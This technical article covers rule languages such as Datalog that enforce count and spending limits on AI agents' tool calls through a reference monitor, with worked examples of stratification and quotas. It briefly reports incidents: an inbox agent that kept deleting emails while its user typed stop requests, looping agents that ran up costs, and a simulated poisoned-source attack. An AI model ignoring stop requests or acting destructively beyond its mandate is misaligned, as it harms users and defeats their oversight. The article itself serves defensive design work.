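# Aggregation and counting in rule languages for tool-call traces

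## Limits on agent tool calls and the rules that state them

An AI agent is a large language model with access to tools that look something up (read an email, list recent bank transactions) or change something in the world (send a payment, delete a file). People who deploy agents often want to restrict what the tools may do, so they write a policy, a set of rules that a separate program applies to each tool call before it runs. Many of these rules limit a total across a series of calls, such as "at most three deletions" or "spend no more than 2,500", so the program has to count or add up what the agent has already done.

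Some newer agent policies use Datalog, a rule language from database research. Datalog gets most of its power from recursion, which lets a rule define a relation in terms of itself, but counts and sums are hard to combine with recursion. Database researchers began studying the problem in the 1980s and took decades to work out when recursive rules with counts or sums have a definite meaning.

### The check before each call

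Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe the loop in which an agent works. A control program, the harness, gives the model the user's task and the history of tool calls and results as context. The model then returns the next tool call or ends the task. If the model returns a call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the history and repeats the loop. A tool call is one request to run an external function, with its arguments and, later, its result. The trace is the recorded sequence of calls and results.

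A policy check sits between the model's request and the tool. Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents, called FORGE. When the agent requests an action, FORGE applies the policy to the facts about that action and earlier events, and derives everything that follows. If a denial follows, FORGE blocks the action. If a permission follows and no denial does, the action runs. If neither follows, a default applies. This enforcement doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack or obeying an instruction.

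How much the check can do depends on its input. In the strictest case, the input is a single call, meaning the tool's name and its arguments. Such a check can forbid a tool, restrict who receives payments, or cap the size of each payment. It cannot limit the total across calls, because it always gives the same answer to the same input. If an agent pays 1,000 to A twice, the two calls are identical, so a check that allows the first also allows the second and any further repeats. Enough small payments will exceed any limit, even with a lower cap on each one, so a per-call rule can guarantee a spending limit only by refusing every payment.

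Palumbo and colleagues point out that some per-call guards also receive conversation history or a record of prior actions, and the argument above does not apply to those. Tiffany and colleagues make a broader case for memory with the task "refund the person who sent me money last week". A plain list of permitted tools would let the agent send any amount to any account. Fixed constraints on the arguments don't solve this either, because nobody knows the right recipient and amount until the agent has read the transactions, so the policy has to refer to an earlier result. A limit on a total also needs memory, but it needs a number computed from all the earlier calls of some kind rather than one particular value.

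### The inbox incident of February 2026

Tiffany and colleagues list emptied inboxes among the harms that agents have already done, citing the case of Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta. Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his weblog, with a description of her screenshot. Yue had asked OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a harness shortens a history that has grown too long for the model, and the shortened version left out her instruction. The screenshot shows the agent running one clean-up command after another, with a comment about looping until everything old was gone, while Yue typed requests to stop between 6:00 and 6:03 pm. The requests had no effect, so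 she ran to the computer itself.

Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Yue's post gives no number, but one command in the screenshot spared recent mail and a list of messages to keep, so "hundreds" is probably more accurate.

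Deleting an old email is ordinary for an inbox assistant, and most of the harm here came from the number of messages deleted. If a program outside the model had kept the count, a limit of, say, twenty deleted messages would have survived the compaction. Yue's lost instruction to ask before acting was a per-call condition, and a monitor that enforced it on each call would also have prevented the damage, so the incident does not support limits on totals alone. A useful limit would have had to count messages rather than calls, because the commands worked in bulk and a limit of three calls could have allowed three commands that each trashed a large part of the inbox.

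An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports a case study from the security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent, with no attacker involved, fell into a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour. The bill came to about $50,000. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes how a looping coding agent bought him $5 credit top-ups, on some days more than twenty, until he had paid just under $500, because he had never set a limit on them.

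OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, describes the same pattern in its 2026 list for language-model applications. According to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*, the cost per turn in OWASP's example rises from about a tenth of a cent to about 50 cents by turn 100. Each request stays within its own budget, but the total across sessions reaches hundreds of dollars. The security company Forcepoint simulated a related attack, in which a poisoned source kept giving a research agent new subtopics. The unprotected agent made 500 tool calls, a ceiling Forcepoint had chosen for the demonstration. The protected agent made one, but it had a depth limit and an automatic cut-off as well as a call budget, so the simulation doesn't show how much the budget alone contributed.

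### Facts, rules and the fixpoint

A Datalog program starts from facts. `spawned(main, buyer)` is one: the agent `main` started a sub-agent, `buyer`. Rules derive further facts from those already present. Palumbo and colleagues open with this one:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule means "deny action *a* if *a* sends something to an outsider, and *a* is tainted, and *a* carries a secret". An action is tainted if untrusted input influenced it. The sign `:-` means "if", each comma means "and", and *a* stands for any action. The part before `:-` is the rule's head, and the part after it is the body.

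Recursion enters when a relation appears in both the head and the body of a rule. Suppose `main` started `buyer`, `buyer` started `searcher`, and `searcher` started `reader`. Two rules define which agents stand under which others, at any depth:

```
under(X, Y) :- spawned(X, Y).
under(X, Z) :- under(X, Y), spawned(Y, Z).
```

An agent is under X if X spawned it, or if an agent already under X spawned it. Without this recursion, a policy author would need one rule for children, another for grandchildren, and so on, and the policy would not cover agents spawned below the last level that has a rule.

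Krötzsch, in *Modern Datalog*, a set of lecture notes, defines the result of such a program by repeated application. Let $D$ be the given facts and let $T_P(I)$ be everything that the rules of program $P$ yield in one round from a set of facts $I$. Then

$$T^0 = D, \qquad T^{i+1} = T_P(T^i) \cup D.$$

The computation stops at the first round that adds nothing. For the four agents it goes like this:

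| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| Start | `spawned(main, buyer)`, `spawned(buyer, searcher)`, `spawned(searcher, reader)` |
| 1 | `under(main, buyer)`, `under(buyer, searcher)`, `under(searcher, reader)` |
| 2 | `under(main, searcher)`, `under(buyer, reader)` |
| 3 | `under(main, reader)` |

A fourth round adds no new facts, so $T^4 = T^3$, and this set is the fixpoint. Krötzsch shows that it is the smallest set that contains the given facts and satisfies all the rules. If every variable in a rule's head also occurs in its body, the set is finite, and for a fixed program its size grows at most polynomially with the data. The order in which an engine applies the rules does not affect the result. Finiteness and order independence are useful in a monitor, which must always reach a verdict and must reach the same one from the same facts.

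Relations like `under` matter for limits because agents delegate. If `main` has 2,500 to spend and its sub-agents can also pay, the sum has to include payments by every agent under `main`, and the recursive relation identifies those agents.

Plain Datalog is also monotone, meaning that new facts can add conclusions but never remove them. If `reader` spawns a fifth agent, every `under` fact derived so far still holds. A limit is not monotone, because a new fact can remove a conclusion. "The agent has made at most three deletions" is true after the third deletion and false after the fourth. Rules with negation can also lose conclusions, as in a rule of Palumbo and colleagues that denies a protected call when no approval exists. The standard precaution is to stratify the program, arranging its rules in layers so that a relation is complete before any rule negates or counts it.

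### Seven calls, counted by hand

The sample run, a small invented example, shows how much a limit leaves unspecified. In it, an agent makes seven calls in eight minutes, and no policy blocks any of them.

| Call | Minute | Action | Deletion attempts so far | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0 | pays 1,000 to A | 0 | 1,000 |
| c2 | 2 | deletes f1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| c3 | 3 | pays 1,000 to B | 1 | 2,000 |
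| c4 | 4 | tries to delete f2 and fails | 2 | 2,000 |
| c5 | 6 | deletes f2 | 3 | 2,000 |
| c6 | 7 | pays 1,000 to A | 3 | 3,000 |
| c7 | 8 | deletes f3 | 4 | 3,000 |

The sample limits are at most 3 deletions and at most 2,500 spent. Each could apply to the whole run or to any 5 minutes of it. The 5-minute version covers the window that ends with the call being checked, including that call. For c7, the window runs from minute 3 to minute 8 and contains the deletion attempts c4, c5 and c7, but no longer c2. For c6, it runs from minute 2 to minute 7 and contains the payments c3 and c6.

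| What the limit covers | Total | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion attempts, whole run | 4 | 3 | exceeded at c7 |
| Successful deletions, whole run | 3 | 3 | within |
| Distinct files deleted, whole run | 3 | 3 | within |
| Deletion attempts, 5 minutes up to c7 | 3 | 3 | within |
| Payments, whole run | 3,000 | 2,500 | exceeded at c6 |
| Payments, 5 minutes up to c6 | 2,000 | 2,500 | within |

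No other 5-minute stretch of the run contains more than three attempts or more than 2,000 in payments. So the same seven calls break both limits or neither, depending on what the policy writer meant.

Part of the ambiguity is about which events count. Call c4 failed and c5 retried it on the same file, so there were four attempts but only three deletions. Someone worried about a runaway loop will want to count attempts, because a loop can keep running while its calls fail, whereas someone worried about lost data will want to count only the files actually deleted. A monitor that counts only successes must also decide on c7 before anyone knows whether that call will succeed.

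The period matters at least as much. A windowed limit of any kind, including the sliding one used here, restricts the rate of spending but not the total. An agent that made two payments of 1,000 in every 5 minutes would never exceed 2,500 in a window, but it would spend 24,000 in an hour. The accounting agent in Mandiant's case study would have hit either kind of limit, windowed or whole-run, but a slow leak over several weeks might hit only a whole-run limit.

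Equal payments can be lost from a sum in Datalog, because a Datalog database is a set of facts and a set holds each member once. If the trace records payments as `pay(a, 1000)`, then c1 and c6 produce the same fact, and the payments add up to 2,000. If the rule collects only the amounts, all three payments collapse into a single 1,000. Both sums are wrong and under the limit. To reach the correct total of 3,000, the facts must include something that distinguishes the calls, such as the call ID in `pay(c1, a, 1000)`, and the rule must sum over a multiset, a collection in which equal items stay separate. The error always lowers a sum of payments, so a spending rule that makes it will tend to allow calls that it should have stopped.

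The hardest question is whether a count may affect the rules that produce what it counts. This feedback arises as soon as the monitor blocks anything, because the count depends on which calls the monitor allows, and which calls it allows depends on the count. For example, no set of allowed deletions among the four attempts in the sample run satisfies the rule "a deletion is allowed if the trace contains at most three allowed deletions". If three or fewer are allowed, the condition holds and the rule allows all four, but if all four are allowed, the condition fails and the rule allows none. Applying the rule repeatedly therefore never reaches a fixpoint.

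The rule works if it is changed to "a deletion is allowed if fewer than three *earlier* deletions were allowed". Then c2, c4 and c5 pass and c7 does not. This works because each count uses only decisions that the monitor has already made. Some recursive relations have no such order. For example, if two agents can vouch for each other, a rule that counts the approved agents who vouch for each agent has no earliest case to start from.

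## Counting after recursion has finished (1980s to early 1990s)

Plain Datalog has no count or sum. But if a rule can test whether two values differ, it can still detect a fourth deletion. Let `deleted(C)` mean that call C is an attempt to delete a file. The sample run breaks the limit of three if it contains four different calls of this kind:

```
over :- deleted(C1), deleted(C2), deleted(C3), deleted(C4),
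        C1 != C2, C1 != C3, C1 != C4,
        C2 != C3, C2 != C4, C3 != C4.
```

The body has four atoms (an atom is a relation applied to its arguments) and six inequalities. Without the inequalities, all four variables could stand for c2. A limit of $n$ takes $n+1$ atoms and $n(n+1)/2$ inequalities, so a limit of 100 takes 101 atoms and 5,050 inequalities. If the call identifiers are ordered, the rule can use `C1 < C2, C2 < C3, C3 < C4` instead, and a limit of 100 takes only 100 comparisons. Either way, the length of the rule fixes the limit, so a policy can't store the limit in a fact such as `limit(main, 100)` and set a different one for another agent.

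Spending limits are even harder to express. One payment of 3,000 breaks the limit of 2,500, but so do 2,501 payments of 1. Even if amounts are whole numbers and the language can add, the limit would require one rule for each number of payments from 1 to 2,501, with more than three million atoms in all.

### A running total along the trace

Recursion can replace this enumeration if the calls have serial numbers. Let `amount(K, X)` mean that call number K paid X, with X = 0 for a call that isn't a payment:

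```
total(0, 0).
total(K+1, S+X) :- total(K, S), amount(K+1, X).
```

For the sample run, the rule derives `total(1, 1000)`, `total(2, 1000)`, `total(3, 2000)` and so on, up to `total(6, 3000)` and `total(7, 3000)`. The total first exceeds 2,500 at call 6. To count deletion attempts, the same rule adds 1 for each attempt and 0 for any other call. The count reaches 4 at call 7.

*The Deductive Database System LDL++*, by Arni, Ong and colleagues, uses the same method to count. It describes a Datalog engine that researchers began in 1989 and finished at UCLA in 2000. A relation called `chain` links each element of a set to the next. The first element gets the number 1, and each later element gets its predecessor's number plus 1. The size of the set is the number of the last element, and finding that element requires negation because it is the one without a successor. In a growing trace, the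 running total `total(7, 3000)` likewise stays true when an eighth call arrives, but "the agent has spent 3,000 in all" may not.

As Krötzsch warns, arithmetic also removes Datalog's guarantee that the set of derived facts is finite, because rules can compute new numbers. The running total still stops at the last call because there is no next amount to add. If a faulty log linked the calls in a loop, the total would grow forever.

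The method fails if the calls are only partly ordered, as when an agent sends several at once. Suppose the agent makes payment c1, then sends payments c3 and c6 together, and then makes call c7. A recursive rule that follows the links from call to call derives a total of 1,000 at c1 and 2,000 at both c3 and c6. At c7 it derives 2,000 again, because each route to c7 passes through only one of the two parallel payments. The true total is 3,000, so the rule misses the breach.

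Any total order would fix this, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of addition, but Datalog can't pick one. Arni and colleagues report that Datalog with stratified negation can't even express whether a set has an odd number of elements, unless the data come with a total order. LDL++ adds a `choice` construct that builds an arbitrary chain, and the answer is the same for every chain. In a language without such a construct, the order has to come from outside, for example from a logger that numbers the calls as they arrive.

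The values can sometimes supply an order. Zucker's informal notes, *Aggregates, Lattices, and Subsumption*, include a recursive sum that adds numbers from smallest to largest and keeps the largest result. He points out that it relies on the numbers being positive. It would also fail on the sample run, where all three payments are 1,000, because each number it adds must be strictly larger than the last, so it would stop at 1,000.

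### Aggregates, groups and layers

An aggregate is a function from a collection of facts to one value, and most Datalog engines supply count and sum ready-made. Krötzsch's definition starts from a relation $R$, a list $G$ of columns to group by, a list $A$ of columns to aggregate, and a function $f$. For a row $t$ of $R$, let $G(t)$ and $A(t)$ be its values in those columns. Then the group for $s$ is

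$$g(s) = \{A(t) \mid t \in R,\ G(t) = s\},$$

and the aggregate yields the pair $(s, f(g(s)))$ for every $s$ that occurs in the grouping columns. This rule, adapted from the notation of the Datalog engine Nemo, adds up payments by recipient:

```
paid_to(R, sum(X, C)) :- pay(C, R, X).
```

The rule groups by R, the variable outside the brackets of `sum`. The variables inside the brackets are the columns to keep, and `sum` adds the first of them. For recipient A the group is {(1000, c1), (1000, c6)}, with sum 2,000. For B it is {(1000, c3)}, with sum 1,000. Other engines use different syntax, and some, such as Soufflé, put the aggregate in the rule's body.

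Under this definition a group with no rows doesn't exist, so a count is never 0. This doesn't affect a rule that denies calls above a limit, but a rule that permits a deletion when the count is below three would never permit the first deletion, because there is no count to compare. Krötzsch fixes this with an extra rule that uses negation to supply the 0.

An engine also has to decide when to compute an aggregate. If it counted halfway through a recursion, it might derive a count of 2 that later facts would make wrong. Zucker describes the traditional answer of waiting until the relation has reached its fixpoint. Negation has to wait for the same reason. Liu and Stoller (2020) explain in *Recursive Rules with Aggregation* that a negation is essentially a count of zero.

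Stratification makes the waiting precise. Each relation $p$ gets a level $\ell(p)$, a natural number, and every rule with head $h$ must meet these conditions:

- $\ell(h) \ge \ell(p)$ for each ordinary atom $p$ in the body;
- $\ell(h) > \ell(q)$ for each negated atom $q$;
- if the rule aggregates, $\ell(h) > \ell(p)$ for every relation $p$ in the body.

The engine applies the rules of the lowest level until nothing more follows, treats the results as fixed, and moves to the next level, so each aggregate rule needs to run only once. Krötzsch's (2025) lecture on negation and aggregates in *Knowledge Graphs* gives a simple test for whether such levels exist. Each relation in a rule's body gets an arrow to the relation in the head, and the arrow is marked if the body relation is negated. The levels exist exactly when no cycle contains a marked arrow, and if there are several ways to assign them,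 all give the same result. The test works for aggregates if their arrows are marked too. It needs only the rules, not the trace, so a policy author can run it before any agent starts.

Systems of the 1980s enforced this condition. According to Arni and colleagues, the predecessor of LDL++, completed in 1988, required programs to be stratified with respect to both negation and aggregates. *The Magic of Duplicates and Aggregates* (Mumick, Pirahesh and Ramakrishnan, 1990) proved that every program with stratified aggregates has exactly one perfect model. Evaluating the program one level at a time computes this model, which is the set of facts that keeps each level as small as possible, given the levels below it.

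### One budget for an agent and its sub-agents

Stratified aggregation is enough for a budget that an agent shares with everything it spawns. Take the earlier chain of four agents from `main` down to `reader`, and suppose that `main` made payment c1, `buyer` made c3 and `reader` made c6. The relation `by(C, Q)` records that agent Q made call C, and `under` is the recursive relation from the earlier example:

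```
team(P, P) :- agent(P).
team(P, Q) :- under(P, Q).
spent(P, sum(X, C)) :- team(P, Q), by(C, Q), pay(C, R, X).
over(P) :- budget(P, B), spent(P, S), S > B.
```

The facts about agents, calls and budgets are given. The relations `under` and `team` can sit on level 1, while `spent` and `over` sit on level 2. The engine finishes the family tree first and then adds up the payments:

| Agent | Calls that count | Spent |
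|---|---|---|
| main | c1, c3, c6 | 3,000 |
| buyer | c3, c6 | 2,000 |
| searcher | c6 | 1,000 |
| reader | c6 | 1,000 |

With a budget of 2,500 for `main`, the program derives `over(main)`. No single agent used more than 1,000, so a separate limit of 2,500 on each agent would have missed the overrun. The program uses both recursion and aggregation, but the recursion finishes before the sum is computed, so the two never interact. Evaluation would terminate even if the `spawned` facts contained a loop, because `under` can contain only the finitely many pairs of existing agents.

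Waiting for the recursion to finish can take a lot of computation when the recursive relation itself contains computed numbers. In *Scaling-Up Reasoning and Advanced Analytics on BigData*, Condie, Das and colleagues (2018) describe a program that derives the length of every route between two points and then takes the minimum. They define the minimum through negation, so a length is minimal if no smaller one exists. The engine therefore has to derive all the lengths first. If the graph has a loop, there are routes of ever greater length, and the engine may never reach the minimum. The budget program avoids this because its recursion handles only agents and it uses the amounts afterwards.

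### Duplicates and call identifiers

The sum in the budget program includes the call identifier C, although it adds only the amounts, because equal payments would otherwise merge. Under Krötzsch's definition, the columns inside the brackets determine which payments stay separate. For the whole sample run, without grouping, the possible sums are:

| Aggregate | Set to add up | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| `sum(X)` | {1000} | 1,000 |
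| `sum(X, R)` | {(1000, A), (1000, B)} | 2,000 |
| `sum(X, C)` | {(1000, c1), (1000, c3), (1000, c6)} | 3,000 |

Only the last is correct. In his example, Krötzsch adds up a company's yearly emissions and keeps the year so that two years with equal emissions both count. This works as long as the company has one figure per year. Payments have no natural label like the year, because an agent can pay the same recipient the same amount twice on the same day.

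Mumick and colleagues treated duplicates the opposite way. SQL, the standard query language of commercial databases, keeps duplicate rows unless the user asks to remove them, whereas the Datalog systems of the time worked only with sets. Mumick and colleagues wanted Datalog to support both. In their language a relation is a set by default, and a name that begins with `all_` makes it a multiset. Their `sum` also counts equal amounts from different rows separately, unless the rule includes the keyword `set`. So if the rows carry call identifiers, a plain sum of X gives 3,000 in their language and 1,000 in Nemo. Someone who moves a spending rule from their language to Nemo could lose two thirds of the total without any error message.

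The paper also considers whether identifiers would make multisets unnecessary. Its example, taken from a Usenet discussion, is a telephone company that records the two numbers, the starting minute and the length in minutes of each call. Two one-minute calls between the same numbers can begin in the same minute and leave identical records. A unique identifier or a finer clock would separate them, but the paper treats allowing duplicates as more convenient, since such cases are rare.

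On balance, identifiers suit an agent's tool calls better than multisets do. Repeats within a minute aren't rare when an agent loops. The accounting agent in Mandiant's case study averaged over 250 calls a minute. A monitor also needs the identifier to attach a result to the right call, for example when c4 fails and c5 succeeds on the same file. And if a fault delivers the same log entry twice, a set with identifiers keeps only one copy, while a multiset counts the duplicate as a second payment.

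When rules are recursive, a multiset semantics must define how many copies of a derived fact exist. Mumick and colleagues count one copy for each derivation tree, which is a distinct way to prove the fact from the given facts. This is useful for lists of parts. Suppose a bicycle has two wheels with 32 spokes each. If the database holds the wheel entry twice and the spoke entry 32 times, there are 64 ways to derive that the bicycle contains a spoke, so the count is 64. The count would be 1 under set semantics, because a set holds each fact only once.

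The same convention would be wrong for the shared budget. If `buyer` had also spawned `reader` directly, there would be two ways to derive that `reader` is under `main`. Counting `reader`'s payment of 1,000 once per derivation would turn it into 2,000 and raise the total for `main` to 4,000. A payment happens once, however many spawning paths lead to the agent that made it, so the family relation should be a set. With multisets, a fact that depends on a loop can also have infinitely many derivations. Mumick and colleagues note that their algorithm may then not terminate, even where ordinary evaluation with sets would.

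### A quota that refers to itself

The budget program adds up payments that have already happened. A monitor has to decide which calls may happen, and a policy author might write its quota as "allow a deletion if fewer than N deletions have been allowed":

```
allowed(C) :- request(C), count{D : allowed(D)} < N.
```

Here `count{D : allowed(D)}` is the number of allowed deletions, which is 0 if there are none. Stratification requires the head to have a higher level than every relation in the count. It rejects the rule because `allowed` would need a higher level than itself.

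Suppose N is 1 and there are two requests, r1 and r2, with no order between them. At the start nothing is allowed, so the count is 0 and the first round allows both. The count is then 2, so the second round allows neither, the third allows both again, and the alternation never ends. Krötzsch's lecture has a parallel case with negation, in which one rule makes a person underage if she isn't an adult and another makes her an adult if she isn't underage. Round-by-round evaluation makes Alice both, then neither. When N is 1, the quota is also a form of negation, because "fewer than one" means "none".

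A better evaluation method wouldn't help, because allowing only one of the two requests also contradicts the rule, since a count of 1 forbids both. The rule has a consistent answer only when there are fewer requests than N. With a limit of three, it has no consistent answer once a third request arrives, even though that request should be allowed. An engine that never discards a derived fact would stop after the first round, but it would have allowed both requests and exceeded the quota of one.

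Part of the problem is that the count includes the call being decided. If the condition becomes "fewer than N *other* deletions", allowing r1 alone is consistent, because there are no other allowed deletions to count for r1 and one for r2. Allowing r2 alone is also consistent. Round-by-round evaluation still alternates between allowing both and allowing neither, but the rule now has two answers instead of none. For the sample run, with four deletion attempts and a limit of three, it has four answers, each with a different attempt refused. Having several answers is reasonable for a quota, which limits how many calls may pass but not which ones. A monitor, however, needs a single verdict for each call, which the rule doesn't provide.

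Researchers don't agree on what such rules mean even when consistent answers exist. Liu and Stoller discuss a program whose only rule is that `p(a)` holds if exactly one thing has property p. The rule is consistent with nothing having the property and with *a* alone having it. Both answers are valid under some published semantics, but only the empty one is valid under others. Stratification avoids the dispute by ruling out the program, but it also rules out quotas.

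### Step numbers restore the answer

The repair, as before, is to count only earlier decisions, and serial numbers let the rules express it. Let `request(K)` mean that call number K asks to delete a file, let `step(K)` mean that a call number K exists, and let `used(K, N)` mean that the monitor has allowed N deletions up to and including call K. A limit of three then becomes:

```
used(0, 0).
allowed(K+1)   :- used(K, N), request(K+1), N < 3.
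used(K+1, N+1) :- used(K, N), allowed(K+1).
used(K+1, N)   :- used(K, N), step(K+1), not allowed(K+1).
```

A spending limit works the same way, with a running sum of allowed payments and the condition that the sum plus the new payment is at most 2,500. If the agent makes the seven calls of the sample run regardless of refusals, the verdicts are:

| Call | Action | Deletions allowed before | Payments allowed before | Verdict |
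|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | pay 1,000 | 0 | 0 | allow |
| c2 | delete f1 | 0 | 1,000 | allow |
| c3 | pay 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | allow |
| c4 | delete f2 | 1 | 2,000 | allow |
| c5 | delete f2 | 2 | 2,000 | allow |
| c6 | pay 1,000 | 3 | 2,000 | refuse |
| c7 | delete f3 | 3 | 2,000 | refuse |

The ordinary test for stratification still rejects this program because `used` depends on `allowed` through a negation and `allowed` depends on `used`, which forms a forbidden cycle. But the individual facts form no cycle. `allowed(7)` depends on `used(6, N)`, which depends on `allowed(6)` and `used(5, N)`, and so on down to `used(0, 0)`.

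*Local stratification* therefore assigns levels to individual facts instead of whole relations. In the quota program, `allowed(K)` can have level $2K-1$ and every fact `used(K, N)` can have level $2K$. Each fact then depends only on facts at lower levels, and bottom-up evaluation gives one answer.

Mumick and colleagues apply the same idea to aggregates and call it *group stratification*. A group may depend on other groups of the same relation, but not on itself. Their example, another parts-list program, calculates the number of spokes in a bicycle by multiplying the number of wheels by the number of spokes in a wheel. The count for the wheel has to be complete before the count for the bicycle begins. A quota that counts all allowed deletions before call K also has this form, since the group for c7 can't contain c7 itself.

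Group stratification has a weakness, since whether a program satisfies it may depend on the data. The parts program is safe only if no part contains itself, and an author can't tell that from the rules. This would be awkward for a policy, because a program that was sound when tested could lose its meaning when a new fact created a cycle. Local stratification has a related difficulty, because no algorithm can decide it for every program with arithmetic.

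LDL++ uses a narrower condition that a compiler can check, which Arni and colleagues call *XY-stratification* and trace to 1993. Every relation in the recursion must have a step argument, and a rule may refer only to the step of its head or to the step just before. To test a program, the compiler puts `new` before each recursive relation at the step of the head and `old` before each one at the previous step, and then deletes the step arguments. If the resulting program is stratified in the ordinary sense, the original is XY-stratified, and therefore also locally stratified. Apart from its starting fact, the quota program becomes:

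```
new_allowed   :- old_used(N), request_now, N < 3.
new_used(N+1) :- old_used(N), new_allowed.
new_used(N)   :- old_used(N), step_now, not new_allowed.
```

The names `request_now` and `step_now` stand for the given facts about the current call. The cycle is gone, so the engine can start from `old_used`, compute `new_allowed`, and then compute `new_used`, and the quota program passes. The version that counts all allowed deletions before K does not have the required form, because it refers to calls more than one step back. An author who wants the compiler's guarantee has to carry the count forward from call to call instead.

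To evaluate the rules, the engine computes the `new` relations from the `old` ones, replaces the old with the new, increases the step number by one and repeats. A monitor that handles one tool call at a time can run the same loop. For this quota, it needs to store only the latest count, however long the trace becomes.

Arni and colleagues warn that the programmer must make sure the loop ends. A rule that copies facts from one step to the next can run forever, and the quota program would do so if its last rule lacked the atom `step(K+1)`. After the seventh call, it would derive a count of 3 for steps 8, 9, 10 and every later number.

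The repair also depends on each step number belonging to only one call. If r1 and r2 both arrived as step 1, the monitor would compare each with the same count of 0 and allow both, even under a quota of one. The count would then rise by only one, because both calls lead to the same fact, `used(1, 1)`. So some component has to order simultaneous requests before the rules apply, and under a quota of one that order determines which request succeeds.

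## First semantics for counts inside recursion (1990 to the 2000s)

One company controls another if it holds more than half of the other's shares, counting shares held by companies it controls. Suppose company A owns 60% of B and 30% of C, and B owns 25% of C. A controls B, so B's 25% of C is added to A's 30%, and A controls C with 55%.

This sum has to be computed inside the recursion, because the shares that go into A's total depend on which companies A controls, and that depends on A's totals. Stratification rejects such rules because it requires a relation to be complete before it is aggregated. Group stratification would accept the rules for these three companies, but it can fail if two companies hold shares in each other.

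An agent policy has the same problem when a bad status spreads from agent to agent. Take the rule that an agent goes into quarantine once at least two agents that fed it data are in quarantine:

```
quarantined(Y) :- flagged(Y).
quarantined(Y) :- agent(Y), count{X : fed(X, Y), quarantined(X)} >= 2.
```

Suppose a scanner has flagged `searcher` and `reader`. The agent `buyer` has received data from `searcher`, `reader` and `main`, and `main` has received data from `reader` and `buyer`. The first round quarantines the two flagged agents. The second round quarantines `buyer`, because two of its sources are now quarantined. The third quarantines `main`, because `reader` and `buyer` are both quarantined. `buyer` and `main` receive data from each other, so neither agent's count of quarantined sources can be complete before the other's begins, even though the result seems obvious.

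### Values that rise

A meaning for programs like these comes from Ross and Sagiv, in *Monotonic Aggregation in Deductive Databases*, first published in 1992. Their company-control program, with longer names and with percentages, is:

```
via(X, X, Y, N) :- owns(X, Y, N).
via(X, Z, Y, N) :- controls(X, Z), owns(Z, Y, N).
held(X, Y, sum(N, Z)) :- via(X, Z, Y, N).
controls(X, Y) :- held(X, Y, N), N > 50.
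```

The fact `via(X, Z, Y, N)` means that X holds N percent of Y through Z, with Z equal to X for shares that X owns directly. For the three companies, the rounds go like this:

| Round | New or changed facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | `via(a, a, b, 60)`, `via(a, a, c, 30)`, `via(b, b, c, 25)` |
| 2 | `held(a, b, 60)`, `held(a, c, 30)`, `held(b, c, 25)` |
| 3 | `controls(a, b)` |
| 4 | `via(a, b, c, 25)` |
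| 5 | `held(a, c, 55)` in place of `held(a, c, 30)` |
| 6 | `controls(a, c)` |

A seventh round changes nothing, because C owns no shares.

Round 5 is where ordinary Datalog breaks down. A new `via` fact removes the old fact `held(a, c, 30)`, so the program isn't monotone in the usual sense. Ross and Sagiv's solution is to compare sets of facts in a different way. They treat the last column as a value from an ordered domain, so the move from 30 to 55 is a rise and not a loss. One set of facts lies below another if each of its facts has a counterpart there with the same other columns and an equal or higher value:

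$$J \sqsubseteq J' \iff \text{for every } p(\bar{x}, c) \in J \text{ there is } p(\bar{x}, c') \in J' \text{ with } c \sqsubseteq c'.$$

Facts without a value column must be present in both. In the sample run, the total is `spent(main, 2000)` after c3 and `spent(main, 3000)` after c6. Neither set contains the other, but the second is higher.

The method also requires one value per group, so `held(a, c, 30)` and `held(a, c, 55)` can't both be true. Ross and Sagiv show that without this requirement, a higher input can produce a lower output. If one rule derives `p(a, 3)` and another derives `p(a, 2)`, the values sum to 5. If the second rule derives `p(a, 3)` instead, the two facts merge and the sum drops to 3. The column Z in `via` prevents this by keeping shares held through different companies separate, and call identifiers do the same for payments. No algorithm can decide for every recursive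 program whether it keeps to one value per group, but Ross and Sagiv give a test on the text of the rules, and any program that passes it meets the requirement.

### Why a least fixpoint exists

As before, $T_P(J)$ is what one round of the rules yields from the facts $J$. Ross and Sagiv call a program $P$ monotonic if higher inputs never give lower outputs:

$$J \sqsubseteq J' \implies T_P(J) \sqsubseteq T_P(J').$$

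They also require the values to form a complete lattice, in which every set of values has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The non-negative numbers with infinity added are one example. The sets of facts then also form a complete lattice, so Tarski's fixpoint theorem guarantees a least fixpoint.

Call $J$ closed if $T_P(J) \sqsubseteq J$, meaning that another round yields nothing higher, and let $L$ be the greatest lower bound of all closed sets. For any closed $J$, $L \sqsubseteq J$ and therefore $T_P(L) \sqsubseteq T_P(J) \sqsubseteq J$. So $T_P(L)$ lies below every closed set, which gives $T_P(L) \sqsubseteq L$. This makes $L$ closed, and applying $T_P$ to both sides shows that $T_P(L)$ is also closed, so $L \sqsubseteq T_P(L)$. Hence $T_P(L) = L$, and $L$ is the least fixpoint because every fixpoint is closed.

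A least fixpoint can exist without any finite computation reaching it. In one of Ross and Sagiv's examples, b is 1 and a is half the sum of all the values, including its own. Successive rounds give a the values 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Its value in the least fixpoint is 1, but no finite number of rounds produces it. The control program does stop, because it adds up a finite list of shareholdings and never adds one total into another.

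Nobody can test monotonicity on every possible set of facts, so Ross and Sagiv also give conditions on single rules. If an aggregate runs over a relation in the same recursion, its result must not fall when values rise or new ones arrive. The same goes for arithmetic and comparisons: a rise in a recursive value must not make a true comparison false or lower the value in the head. The usual aggregates pass under these orders:

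| Aggregate | Values | "Higher" means |
|---|---|---|
| count | any facts | larger |
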